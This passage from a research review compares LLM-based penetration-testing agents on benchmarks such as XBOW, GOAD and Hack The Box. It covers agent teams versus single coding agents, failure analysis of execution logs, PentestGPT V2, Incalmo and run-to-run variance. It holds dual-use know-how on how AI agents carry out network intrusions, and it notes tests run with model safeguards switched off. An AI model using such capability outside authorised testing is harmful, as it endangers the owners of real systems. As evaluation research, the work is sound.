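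The researchers then removed the knowledge bases from six systems. A knowledge base is stored material, such as notes on techniques or examples of past attacks, that an agent can consult during a test. Four systems scored higher without theirs. Cruiser rose from 42 to 57, LuaN1aoAgent from 83 to 90, CyberStrikeAI from 55 to 61 and H-Pentest from 48 to 49. The other two scored lower, with XBow-Competition falling from 77 to 71 and CTFSOLVER from 88 to 84.

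Most of these changes are small enough to come from one or two runs going differently. Cruiser's is the most convincing because its cause is visible in the logs. Its knowledge base contained examples of passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it often failed to get past a simple login page. Without them, it worked out the right password itself. The other systems rarely searched their knowledge bases, so a large effect is less likely. LuaN1aoAgent consulted its knowledge base in only half of 44 runs, usually once.

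Stored knowledge did help CTFSOLVER on one challenge, which runs a version of the Apache web server with a publicly documented vulnerability. The 13 systems and two coding agents identified the vulnerability in 25 of 30 runs but exploited it in only eight. CTFSOLVER succeeded both times because its knowledge base included a tested exploit for this exact flaw, which it tried automatically. It failed both times after the researchers removed the knowledge base. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 could solve the same challenge fairly reliably from what they had learned in training.

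Zhu and colleagues had found a much clearer benefit from giving documents to their GPT-4 specialists. Each specialist received only material on its own kind of flaw, whereas most of the systems that Peng and colleagues tested left the agent to decide when to search and which results to trust. The newer model that Peng and colleagues used may also have needed less outside information.

### Chained flaws and stronger models

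Teams might do best when an attack depends on combining several findings. One of the medium challenges tests this, because the agent can reach the flag only by combining a weakness in the application's file upload with another in how it loads page templates.

Ten of the 30 runs failed to find all the flaws. Another 11 found them but did not combine them, four tried to combine them and made a mistake, and five succeeded. CTFSOLVER, LuaN1aoAgent, SickHackShark and the two plain coding agents each succeeded in one of their two runs.

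Peng and colleagues regard CTFSOLVER's success as a lucky accident. They give LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark more credit because both keep an explicit record of important findings and use it in later decisions. Both also identified the need to combine flaws in their failed runs, but LuaN1aoAgent had misidentified the application's programming language early on, and SickHackShark took the result of its own test for the flag. The researchers conclude that explicit records let a system combine flaws consistently.

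The logs make it plausible that explicit records help DeepSeek v3.2, but two runs per system are too few to show that the records make the difference. Each of the two plain coding agents also succeeded once and attempted the combination in its other run. On this challenge, they did at least as well as the systems with special memory structures.

Using a stronger model had a clearer effect. The three single-agent systems had all failed this challenge with DeepSeek v3.2. When Peng and colleagues ran them with Claude Opus 4.6, all three completed the attack in both runs. A record of findings may therefore compensate for a model's difficulty in connecting them, and matter less when the model can connect them itself.

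The researchers also tried five models in both CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition on all 22 challenges. The scores are again out of 130.

| Backbone model | CTFSOLVER (team) | XBow-Competition (single agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2 | 91 | 68 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 88 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 |

The team usually outperformed the single agent, but the single agent did better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. CTFSOLVER limits each of its parallel agents to 30 rounds, while XBow-Competition allows 100, and Gemini often ran out of rounds in CTFSOLVER when it was close to a solution.

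GPT-5.2's low scores are also partly due to the scaffold. XBow-Competition ends a run when the agent replies without calling a tool, and GPT-5.2 sometimes stopped calling tools after about 20 rounds and began to summarise. Dhakal and colleagues found that the same model solved about four-fifths of the whole benchmark in a different scaffold. The two experiments used different sets of challenges, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but GPT-5.2's score in one scaffold clearly doesn't measure its performance in general.

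### Adding an evaluator and a planner

Peng and colleagues compared systems that differ in many ways. Bouchari and colleagues instead built three designs from the same parts, each differing from the last by one main addition. They chose 30 XBOW challenges covering 14 kinds of flaw and first solved them all by hand, which let them see where an agent went wrong.

The first design is a single agent, the executor, which explores the application, decides what to try and tries it. It can run shell commands and Python programs. The second adds an evaluator, another agent that reads the executor's reason for each action before the executor acts. If the reason seems poor, the evaluator blocks the action and suggests a better approach, at most three times. The third adds a planner, which receives the results of an initial exploration, identifies the likely flaw and writes a plan that both the executor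 and the evaluator work from.

All three designs used GPT-5 and had at most 50 steps per run. The researchers ran each design three times on every challenge.

| Design, all on GPT-5 | Solved at least once (of 30) | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs (of 90) | Average steps | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 799 s |
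| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 926 s |

Adding agents raised the number of challenges solved in all three runs from 12 to 14 to 16, but did not increase the number a design could solve at its best. Cost fell by about a third, while the time per run nearly tripled.

The cost seems to have fallen because the full team gave up sooner on unsuccessful runs. In the logs, it tended to stop after about 40 steps, whereas the single executor often continued to the 50-step limit. Successful runs took about 11 steps in every design, so the extra agents did not find a shorter way to the flag. In one failed run, the executor found a way past a filter by step 31 and then spent many of its remaining steps searching the site's image files for the flag. Bouchari and colleagues call this kind of unfocused search "scholar-like enumeration".

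An evaluator without a plan could only judge each action on its own, and its rejection rate rose from about 5% of steps on easy challenges to 18% on hard ones. When the evaluator had a plan to compare the actions against, the rate stayed between 11% and 15%.

Bouchari and colleagues credit the planner with the largest improvement, but their figures are mixed. Adding the evaluator produced five more successful runs and saved 26 cents per challenge. Then adding the planner produced three more and saved a further 5 cents, though it reduced the number of steps more than the evaluator had. Each addition increased the number of consistently solved challenges by two, for a total gain of four. Improvement at both stages makes chance a less likely explanation, but with a gain this small, another set of challenges could give a noticeably different result.

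The planner named the right flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges. The team solved 19 of those and failed to carry out the attack in the other four. In the remaining seven, no agent recognised the flaw. Recognising flaws was therefore a bigger obstacle for this team than exploiting them. The planner did not overcome that obstacle, since the executor alone had also solved 19 challenges at its best.

The backbone model affected how many challenges the agents solved. With the older GPT-4.1, the executor solved only nine, less than half as many as with GPT-5.

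The researchers also ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, and it solved 19 as well. They call this comparable to their own designs, but Claude Code had only one run per challenge. In a single run, the executor solved 15 challenges on average and the full team just under 18, so Claude Code did slightly better than either. It used a different model and, at $1.26 per challenge, cost about twice as much as the full team, but it took less than a third of the time.

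Because every configuration with a recent model reached the same 19, Bouchari and colleagues suggest that language models have fundamental limits in reasoning about security. They point to business logic, race conditions and slow, step-by-step extraction of data from a database. They acknowledge that some of the failures had simpler causes. Their agents had no browser to run cross-site scripting attacks in, and their own designs could only send requests one after another, which makes a race condition very hard to exploit. Results with a newer model have since made such limits look unlikely.

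### Ordinary coding agents as a baseline

Dhakal and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't credit an architecture with a score that may come from a newer model, or from a coding agent's ordinary ability to write a program, run it and learn from the result. They say that researchers who claim a benefit for the architecture need to show that it beats a good coding agent with the same model and a similar budget.

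Few researchers have run controlled comparisons of agent teams with single agents. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security (2026)*, a review of work on security agents, reports that 9% of papers compare their system with a plain language model and 26% test it with parts removed. About 28% compare it with another agent system, but the two systems often differ in several respects.

Dhakal and colleagues first ran three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, on all 104 challenges with GPT-5. Each agent had two complete runs, with a spending limit of 75 cents per challenge. Codex solved 70 challenges in each run, OpenCode 57 and 54, and Pi 58 and 46. Codex spent more than twice as much as the others, largely because it kept working for longer when its first approaches failed.

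The researchers then gave Codex two versions of additional instructions about security testing. It solved an average of 61 challenges with one version and 64 with the other, compared with 70 without them, and it cost more. Codex's results also varied from run to run (only 59 challenges were solved in both runs), so the experiment is better evidence that such instructions don't help than that they do harm.

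To estimate the contribution of a specialised architecture, Dhakal and colleagues subtract the coding agent's average solve rate from the published solve rate of the specialised system:

Δ = P − C

Here P is the published rate, C is Codex's average over two runs with the closest available model, and Δ is the part of the published rate that Codex does not account for. They apply this calculation to MAPTA and to PentestGPT V2, which Deng and colleagues presented alongside their study of failed runs.

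| Specialised system | Model | Published rate (P) | Codex average (C) | Difference (Δ) | Codex, solved in either run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

Dhakal and colleagues think specialised architectures help, but much less than the headline scores imply. MAPTA also cost less than Codex, at 21 cents per challenge compared with 27 cents.

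Even these differences are uncertain evidence for teams. MAPTA's coordinator achieved its score alone, so the 9.6-point difference is between two single-agent scaffolds. It does not measure the effect of dividing the work, although Dhakal and colleagues list multiple roles among MAPTA's components. The choice of coding agent also matters more than the difference they are trying to explain, since MAPTA's lead would have been 23.5 points against OpenCode.

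The number of attempts may explain PentestGPT V2's lead over Codex. If the 85% is a best-of-three result, like others that Deng and colleagues report, it is fairer to compare it with the 88.5% of challenges that Codex solved in at least one of two runs, and PentestGPT V2 then has no lead. If the 85% comes from single attempts, its 5.2-point lead remains.

Dhakal and colleagues did not run either specialised system themselves. They also had to repair about 40 of the 104 challenges, so their version of the benchmark may differ from those the earlier researchers used. These problems could shift the comparison in either direction, and a modest shift could erase the five-point difference.

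Their comparison of models avoids most of these problems, because the scaffold and the challenges stay the same. Codex solved an average of 67.3% of the challenges per run with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, it solved 96 challenges in each run and solved 99 at least once. The researchers raised the spending limit for the newer models, but this explains little of the gain, since GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges for 75 cents or less each.

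GPT-5.5 also succeeded in about 86% of its attempts at business-logic challenges, and even GPT-5 succeeded in 79% when run in Codex. So at least part of the trouble that Bouchari and colleagues' agents had with such flaws came from the scaffold, the step limit or the choice of challenges.

### Capability, or consistency and economy

Agent teams may succeed because they can solve problems that a single agent with the same model can't, or because they help the model solve more consistently and cheaply the problems it can already solve some of the time.

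On small web applications, the second explanation fits the results better. In Bouchari and colleagues' experiment, the best-case score stayed at 19 while consistency rose and cost fell. Lin and colleagues found no real difference on Cybench between ARTEMIS and a simpler single agent with GPT-5. The evidence for added capability comes mainly from the hard challenges and chained flaws in Peng and colleagues' experiment, and consists of a few successes with DeepSeek v3.2. With Claude Opus 4.6, single agents completed the same chained attack every time.

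The distinction is less clear for someone who pays for one test, because that test may miss a flaw that the system finds only some of the time.

The evidence on whether teams are more economical is also mixed. In Dhakal and colleagues' runs with GPT-5, failed attempts by Codex cost an average of 50 cents and successful ones 15 cents, so any design that gives up sooner will save money, even if it is no better at finding flaws. Giving up early only means a missed flag on a benchmark where every application has a flaw, but on a real application it could leave a vulnerability undiscovered. Bouchari and colleagues' agent team saved money but took much longer.

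The related dispute over whether the architecture or the model matters more depends partly on what "architecture" means. Changing the model can have a very large effect. Codex gained 25 percentage points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that 19 models, run in one general scaffold against 300 servers, had success rates from 10.7% to 69.3%. Those models varied widely in quality, so a choice between two leading models would matter less.

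Changing the scaffold can have an equally large effect. With DeepSeek v3.2, Peng and colleagues' 13 systems scored from 18 to 88 points out of 130. Even among ordinary coding agents with GPT-5, Codex's solve rate was 17 percentage points higher than Pi's. But the number of agents explains little of this variation. Judging from the logs, more basic features of the scaffold seem to matter more, such as whether it keeps important findings, shows the model the application's full reply and lets it continue for long enough.

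Codex's results on cross-site scripting qualify Jaswal and Baghel's claim that architecture matters as much as the model. With GPT-5 and no special procedure for these flaws, Codex reached 72%, compared with 87% for AWE and 57% for MAPTA, so about half of AWE's lead over MAPTA may reflect MAPTA's weakness on such challenges. AWE still did better than Codex while using Claude Sonnet 4, probably a weaker model than GPT-5, which is evidence that its prepared procedure helps. But Codex overtook AWE with newer models, reaching 94% with GPT-5.2 and 96% with GPT-5.5. AWE's low cost is a more lasting argument for its design, since its run through the whole benchmark cost $7.73, compared with about $70 for Codex with GPT-5.5.

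A scaffold that makes up for a model's weakness can thus become unnecessary when a better model arrives. Codex with GPT-5.5, the newest model in these comparisons, missed only eight of the XBOW benchmark's 104 challenges per run. A team could do almost no better on that benchmark, so a useful comparison with the models of late 2026 would need larger or harder targets.

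## Execution logs: where long tests break down

Most attacks in the XBOW benchmark take only a few steps. A longer test, in which an agent has to get through several machines or combine many findings, can fail in ways that a short one rarely does. Researchers study these failures by reading execution logs, which record what an agent wrote, which tools it ran and what those tools returned. Peng and colleagues read logs of attacks on small web applications, as did Bouchari and colleagues. Deng and colleagues examined 200 logs, which also include attacks on whole machines and networks.

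These logs come from PentestGPT, VulnBot, the single agent AutoPT, the agent team PentestAgent, and Cochise, a system specialised for corporate Windows networks. Deng and colleagues ran all five on the XBOW benchmark, 13 practice machines, and Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a simulated corporate network of five Windows machines. To take over GOAD, an agent has to use the passwords and access it gains on one machine to get into the next. Two researchers independently labelled the cause of each failed attempt, then settled disagreements by discussion.

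### Missing tools and poor planning

In 42% of the failures, which Deng and colleagues call "capability gaps", the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge. Typically it named the right attack but got the command wrong, didn't have the program it needed or misread its output. The other 58% were planning failures, which they call "complexity barriers". In these, the agent had already used its tools successfully in the same session but chose its next step badly or lost track of what it had found.

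The most common planning failure, at 18% of all failures, was forgotten context, such as a lost login. Models can forget information even when it is still in the context window. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave three older models 50 short instructions, each preceded by varying amounts of realistic tool output. The models followed more than 90% of the instructions correctly until the window was 40% full, but only 61% when it was 80% full.

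In 16% of the failures, the agent followed its first promising lead before looking around properly, so it missed an easier way in. PentestGPT was prone to this on the practice machines, where it took an average of 12.4 steps along one path before trying another.

In another 12% of the failures, the agent kept doing reconnaissance and never attacked, even when it had enough information to do so. In the last 12%, the agent completed individual stages but didn't join them into a full attack. For example, it might gain access to one machine but fail to use that access against the next.

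The mix of failure causes changes with the number of steps. XBOW challenges usually take one to three steps, and 68% of the failures there came from missing tools or knowledge. Attacks on GOAD take five to ten steps, and 79% of the failures there came from planning. This makes sense, since each extra step gives the agent more to remember and another decision to make. The overall figure of 58% therefore depends on how many logs came from each benchmark. A sample with more web challenges would have had a larger share of failures from missing tools or knowledge.

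### How far a log explains a failure

A log is good evidence of what an agent did. If the agent found a password early on and searched for the same password an hour later, the log shows both events. The reason for the second search is harder to establish, because a log can't show what the agent would have done with a better tool or a better memory. To find that out, researchers have to change one of these and run the test again.

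Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the tool documentation and instructions it had lacked, and its solve rate on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%, so some of its failures came from missing knowledge. But the added material removed only about 15% of its failures (11 of 73 percentage points), far less than the 68% that the researchers' coding of the failures would suggest. The material may not have filled every gap, or PentestGPT may have solved one problem and then failed at another.

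A practice machine called Falafel shows how much the coding can depend on judgement. PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords from the machine's website and made 47 failed attempts to unscramble them. The researchers' newer system, PentestGPT V2, abandoned this approach and found a flaw in how the login page compared passwords, so it didn't need to unscramble them.

PentestGPT's failure could be classified in three ways, each suggesting a different remedy. It looks like early commitment, but Deng and colleagues also say that the model's context had deteriorated too far for it to return to an earlier clue, which would make the problem forgotten context. Missing knowledge is also a reasonable label, because PentestGPT V2 recognised the flaw with the help of a document from its library.

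The researchers don't report how often the two coders agreed before they discussed their labels, so it is unclear how many of the 200 failures were borderline. The division between the two broad classes is probably more reliable than the exact percentages for the four planning failures. But that division is also uncertain when one failure leads to another, such as when an agent gets a command wrong, concludes that the target is secure and abandons the right path.

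### Five systems on a newer model

Deng and colleagues argue that many designs make up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Summaries help when the context window is small, separate roles help when a model follows long instructions poorly, and a library of tool documentation helps when the model doesn't know the tools. If this is right, the differences between systems should shrink as models improve.

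On XBOW, the five systems solved between 27% and 39% of the challenges with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The gap between the weakest and strongest systems fell from 12 to 9 percentage points, which the researchers describe as a halving because they measure it relative to the weakest system's score. On the practice machines, the systems compromised four to six machines each with GPT-4o. With GPT-5, Cochise again compromised four, while the others compromised seven or eight. The researchers report that these results also converged, but their range for GPT-5 leaves out Cochise.

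Their later results weaken the argument further. With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, the four general-purpose systems solved between 50% and 61% of the XBOW challenges, an 11-point gap that is almost the same as with GPT-4o. There is therefore much stronger evidence that a newer model raises every system's XBOW score than that it makes the systems perform alike.

Progress on the network was slower. The four general-purpose systems took over none of GOAD's five machines with GPT-4o, one each with GPT-5, and one or two with GPT-5.2. Cochise took over one with GPT-4o and two with GPT-5, probably because it has attack methods made for such networks.

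### PentestGPT V2 and its difficulty estimate

Deng and colleagues attribute the planning failures to agents' inability to estimate how many steps a path will take. Without that estimate, an agent has no basis for deciding when to persist, explore or give up. The team designed PentestGPT V2 to make this estimate. PentestGPT V2 is a single agent, although its predecessor had several modules.

The estimate combines four signals: how many steps seem to remain, how strong the evidence for the suspected flaw is, how full the context window is, and how well earlier attempts on the same path have gone. If a path looks hard, the agent gathers more information. If it looks easy, the agent attacks. For paths in between, the model decides. The software abandons a path that still looks hard after repeated attempts, but reconsiders it if the agent finds something relevant elsewhere, such as a new password.

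Language models predict the number of remaining steps poorly. In a pilot study of 50 logs, GPT-4o was wrong by 4.2 steps on average. It was better at ranking paths by length, with a rank correlation of 0.71 with the true order (1 is perfect). PentestGPT V2 therefore uses only the relative estimates.

The system has two other main parts. A tool layer gives the agent a documentation library and 38 security tools in a fixed format. A memory records machines, passwords and open sessions outside the context window and returns only what is relevant to the current path. The researchers began with an agent that had only a command line and added one part at a time, using GPT-5.2 throughout. Each row of the table includes the parts in the rows above it.

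| Configuration | XBOW challenges solved | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD machines (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Tool layer added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Difficulty estimate and attack tree added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Memory added (full system) | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The network results fit the researchers' diagnosis. Better tools alone added no machines on GOAD, while planning and memory added one each. These are small numbers from a single network, but the full system took over the same four machines in all three runs, so its score is probably not luck. A GOAD run typically took about three hours and cost $28.50.

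The web results fit the logs less well. Planning and memory together added 17 points on XBOW, compared with 14 from the tool layer, even though tools had seemed from the logs to be the main problem there. GPT-5.2 may already be better at using the tools than the older models in the logs were, which would leave planning as the larger obstacle. If so, the proportions of the two classes of failure will keep changing as models improve.

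The tests also don't fully separate the effect of the difficulty estimate from that of the attack tree, since the researchers added them together. Their tuning runs on other practice machines come closer. In those runs, the agent completed 74% of subtasks when the software used difficulty in choosing a path and 68% when it didn't. That gain is modest, and it may be somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the system's settings on these same runs.

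In their introduction, Deng and colleagues make a larger claim, that difficulty estimates cut planning failures from 58% to 27% while tool failures stayed the same. The 58% is a share of all failures, so if it fell to 27%, the share of tool failures would rise to 73%. They may mean the number of failures, but the 27% figure doesn't appear in their experimental results.

Deng and colleagues tested their own system, which they had tuned, against rivals running with default settings and their original tools. They acknowledge that the rivals' original designers might have got better results from those systems. A useful check is the agent with only a command line, which solved 54% of the XBOW challenges and took over two GOAD machines, about as well as the four older systems did with the same model. PentestGPT V2's lead over an ordinary coding agent is also smaller than its lead over those systems.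 Its 85% on XBOW was the best of three runs. The average was 83%, about three points above the average Dhakal and colleagues measured for Codex with GPT-5.2.

A live competition on the practice site Hack The Box was a harder test because the machines were new and nobody had published solutions. Using Claude Opus 4.1, PentestGPT V2 compromised 10 of 13 machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It compromised all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the hardest category.

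One practice machine, PlayerTwo, exposes a weakness in the difficulty estimate. The way into the machine was a game that communicated in an undocumented format. PentestGPT V2 found the game, failed a few times and abandoned the path, as its design required. The system can't distinguish a hopeless path from one that needs an original idea, because both produce repeated failures. A defender would want to know about such abandoned paths, since a more inventive attacker may get in through them.

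### What agents lose between stages

A later review of many more studies came to a similar conclusion. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* that five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. They divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to keeping access after a break-in, and looked at what an agent needs to get from one stage to the next.

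The reviewers found that agents often handle individual stages well but lose track of credentials, login sessions and network routes between machines from one stage to the next. Agents also attach facts to the wrong account or machine, treat plausible output as proof that an action worked, and pass their errors on to other agents on the team. The reviewers trace most failures in lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to another) to an outdated picture of the network.

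A memory can keep an agent from forgetting information, but the information may still become outdated. PentestGPT V2's memory can keep a password available for the whole test, but the password may stop working in the meantime. An agent might also save a session and return to it after the application has logged it out. If the agent doesn't notice, it may conclude that the page is secure because the application refused its request. To prevent this, the system has to recheck stored facts before relying on them.

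Before an agent tries a password it has found, the reviewers want a record of where the password came from, whose it is, when it expires and which targets the agent may try it on. This record would help the agent avoid mistakes and help keep the test within the owner's limits.

The review cites a benchmark, PentestEval, in which 31% of end-to-end attacks succeeded. Agents could have a similar success rate without losing any information between stages, because an agent that succeeds at each of seven stages 85% of the time would complete all seven about 32% of the time (0.85⁷). The evidence for lost information comes from logs in which an agent had a fact and later failed to use it or used it wrongly.

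### Incalmo in the laboratory

Markovic mentions one system, Incalmo, that did much better than its rivals on laboratory networks. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the language model doesn't issue individual commands. The model plans with five kinds of task: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining more privileges, searching for information and copying data out. Ordinary, prewritten programs carry out the tasks. The software also stores findings about the network in a database and can work out possible routes to a target, so the model doesn't have to keep all of this in its context.

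The researchers built 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each and ran Incalmo with Claude Sonnet 4 five times on each network. Incalmo reached at least one target in at least one run on 37 of the 40 networks. The best of the other systems, an agent with a command line and instructions written with an expert's help, did so on three.

Incalmo was also fairly consistent, succeeding in all five runs on 28 networks. But it reached every target on only nine, even when the researchers combined the results of all five runs. That figure matters more to a defender than the 37 networks where it reached at least one target. In some runs the model stopped after reaching one target, although it could have used the software to find further routes.

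Singer and colleagues also read the logs of the other systems and compared the agents' actions with a reference solution they wrote for each network. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of the command-line agent's actions were irrelevant to the solution, and between 6% and 41% of its relevant tasks contained errors. In one run, the agent used 108 commands, one of which returned more than 30,000 characters of file names. PentestGPT stopped after six commands at most, too early to have this problem. Using a reference solution requires less judgement than free labelling, but it can make a reasonable alternative look irrelevant.

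Component tests suggest that the prepared tasks contributed most to Incalmo's success. When the researchers removed them, leaving the model with 19 more detailed actions, none of ten models reached a target on any of ten networks. When they instead denied the model access to the database and route finder, it succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. Incalmo failed on all three networks tested when agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced all five prepared programs, but succeeded on all three when an agent replaced only the program for moving between machines.

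These results seem to conflict with PentestGPT V2's, where better tools did not improve results on a network. This is partly because Incalmo's programs also make decisions. When the model requests a move to another machine, the program looks up possible routes and picks a suitable attack, which Deng and colleagues would probably count as planning. Whether a failure counts as a tool failure or a planning failure therefore depends on how much of the decision the designers have built into the tool.

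Incalmo failed completely on three networks because they required a kind of planning that its tasks didn't cover. An agent had to scan each network from outside and then again from a machine inside, where more of the network is visible. The model didn't seem to account for the possibility that the two scans could give different results. This resembles the outdated picture that the San Bernardino reviewers describe.

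### Incalmo on a live network

Lin and colleagues included Incalmo when they compared agents with professional testers on a university's live network. Incalmo stalled in early reconnaissance and reported no vulnerabilities. Lin and colleagues blame its "rigid task graph" in a single sentence, but give no log analysis to support the claim.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Incalmo, as Singer and colleagues describe it, lets the model combine the five kinds of task in any order, but it fixes the list of tasks and the programs that carry them out. If a scan takes too long or returns something its program doesn't expect, the model can't simply write a different command.

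The size of the network may also have mattered. It had about 8,000 machines, at least 160 times as many as any of the laboratory networks, and Singer and colleagues had found their route finder fast enough for networks of hundreds. Lin and colleagues also ran Incalmo on GPT-5, a model Incalmo's designers had been unable to evaluate because OpenAI's safeguards blocked it from carrying out attacks. It would take further runs to tell whether the stall came from the structure, the size of the network, the model or some combination.

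The laboratory result also has limits. The same researchers designed the system and the networks, every network contained known vulnerabilities that led to a target, and nobody was defending it. They based some of the networks on reports of real break-ins, including the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, so the types of attack were realistic. But a real network has far more machines that don't lead to a target, and an agent has to get past these before a good attack plan can help.

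### When a fixed structure helps

*Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* compares a fixed structure with a free one more directly. It tests a system in which the model chooses from a prepared tree of 30 techniques against PentestGPT, in which the model writes the tree itself. Both systems attacked ten practice machines with 103 subtasks in total, and a person could run the commands.

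| Model | Subtasks completed, model writes the tree | Subtasks completed, prepared tree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 16.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 78.6% |

The prepared tree helped the two weaker models a great deal and GPT-4 very little. The logs help explain why. When Gemini 1.5 wrote its own tree, it sometimes started again from scratch and asked for a scan whose results it already had. The prepared tree prevented this because the software recorded which tasks were complete. GPT-4 could mostly keep its place without the prepared tree, though *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* reports that it then needed about three times as many queries.

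On the two hard machines, all three models got exactly as far with the prepared tree as GPT-4 did on its own. One machine depended on an obscure vulnerability, and the other required more skilful use of a testing tool than the models could manage. A list of techniques can guide a model's next step, but it doesn't supply the knowledge needed to carry out a difficult attack.

A fixed structure therefore helps most when designers can foresee the steps and the model would otherwise repeat itself, lose its place or get commands wrong. Incalmo's laboratory networks met these conditions. In web applications, familiar flaws such as cross-site scripting meet them far better than business-logic flaws do. Designers can make stalls less likely by letting the agent leave the structure when it stops making progress, but this brings back some of the mistakes the structure was meant to prevent.

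The balance is also shifting as models improve, and the failure rates in these studies come from models that are now old. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had not planted a way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects because the models' safeguards were off and, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the result weakens the claim that agents will fail at long attacks however good the model is.

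A fixed structure may still be useful with a strong model because it limits what the agent can do. According to the paper on the prepared tree, this helps when an owner wants to test for one specific threat or can't risk damage to the system.

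## Repeated runs: how consistently an agent succeeds

An agent that gets stuck on a target may succeed on its next attempt, even with the same model and scaffold. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) reports that repeated runs of one prototype against one test system find different vulnerabilities. Results also vary when models look for flaws in code. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), researchers gave each model the same prompt and plugin (an add-on program) three times. No model gave fully consistent results, though Gemini came close. The researchers found some of the others "comparable to a coin flip".

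### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In practice, repeated runs differ even at temperature zero, the setting at which the software should always pick the most likely token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) lists several causes, such as differences in hardware and in how the servers group requests. These differences slightly change the rounding of numbers, which can be enough to change which token is most likely.

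Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of agents on 500 programming tasks. Most pairs of runs first differed within the first 1% of the text. In one pair at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens in both runs, then used slightly different words to describe how it would look for a piece of code. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. Small differences can grow like this because each step depends on everything the model has already written.

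A penetration test involves many random decisions. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers whose repeated scans of unchanged code returned different numbers of findings, and gives a simple formula to explain why. If a run contains L random decisions, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way twice, the chance that two runs agree on every decision is at most κ^L. With κ = 0.99 and 200 decisions, this upper limit is about 13%. Two runs can reach the same result through different decisions, so the formula overstates how often the results will differ.

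Runs can also differ for reasons outside the model. Most scaffolds call the model over the internet, and a call can fail when the provider's servers are overloaded. If the scaffold doesn't retry the call, the run ends early and counts as a failure, even if the agent could have succeeded.

Leaving fewer choices to the model seems to make results steadier. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) compares Claude Code with CheckMate, which adds a more structured planning engine. CheckMate succeeded in all three runs of every task, while Claude Code did so on about 75% of tasks. CheckMate's cost and running time also varied less than a third as much, relative to their averages. But CheckMate's designers ran this test themselves, and three runs per task are too few to show that the system never fails.

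### At least once, or every time

Suppose that each run succeeds with probability p and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. A single run fails with probability 1 − p, so all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives two formulas:

Chance of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chance of success in all k runs = p^k

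Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents in jobs such as customer service, introduced pass^k because such agents have to succeed every time. The table shows both measures for three runs.

| Chance of success in one run (p) | At least one success in three | Success in all three |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58% | 2% |
| 85% | Over 99% | 61% |

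The weaker system's best-of-three score is therefore more than twice its single-run success rate. The stronger system scores almost perfectly, even though it fails at least once in 39% of sets of three runs. Best-of-three scoring also narrows the gap between them, because the stronger system is 3.4 times as likely to succeed in a single run but its best-of-three score is only 1.7 times as high.

Best-of-three scoring also depends on knowing which run succeeded. A real application has no flag to check, so its owner would receive three different reports and have to investigate them all, and each extra run can add false findings. Repeated runs also cost more, and *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* points out that they may reveal a test that is meant to be secret.

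Coding agents can solve many more tasks at least once in several runs than they solve in every run. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, models solved two to three times as many tasks at least once in three runs as they did in all three.

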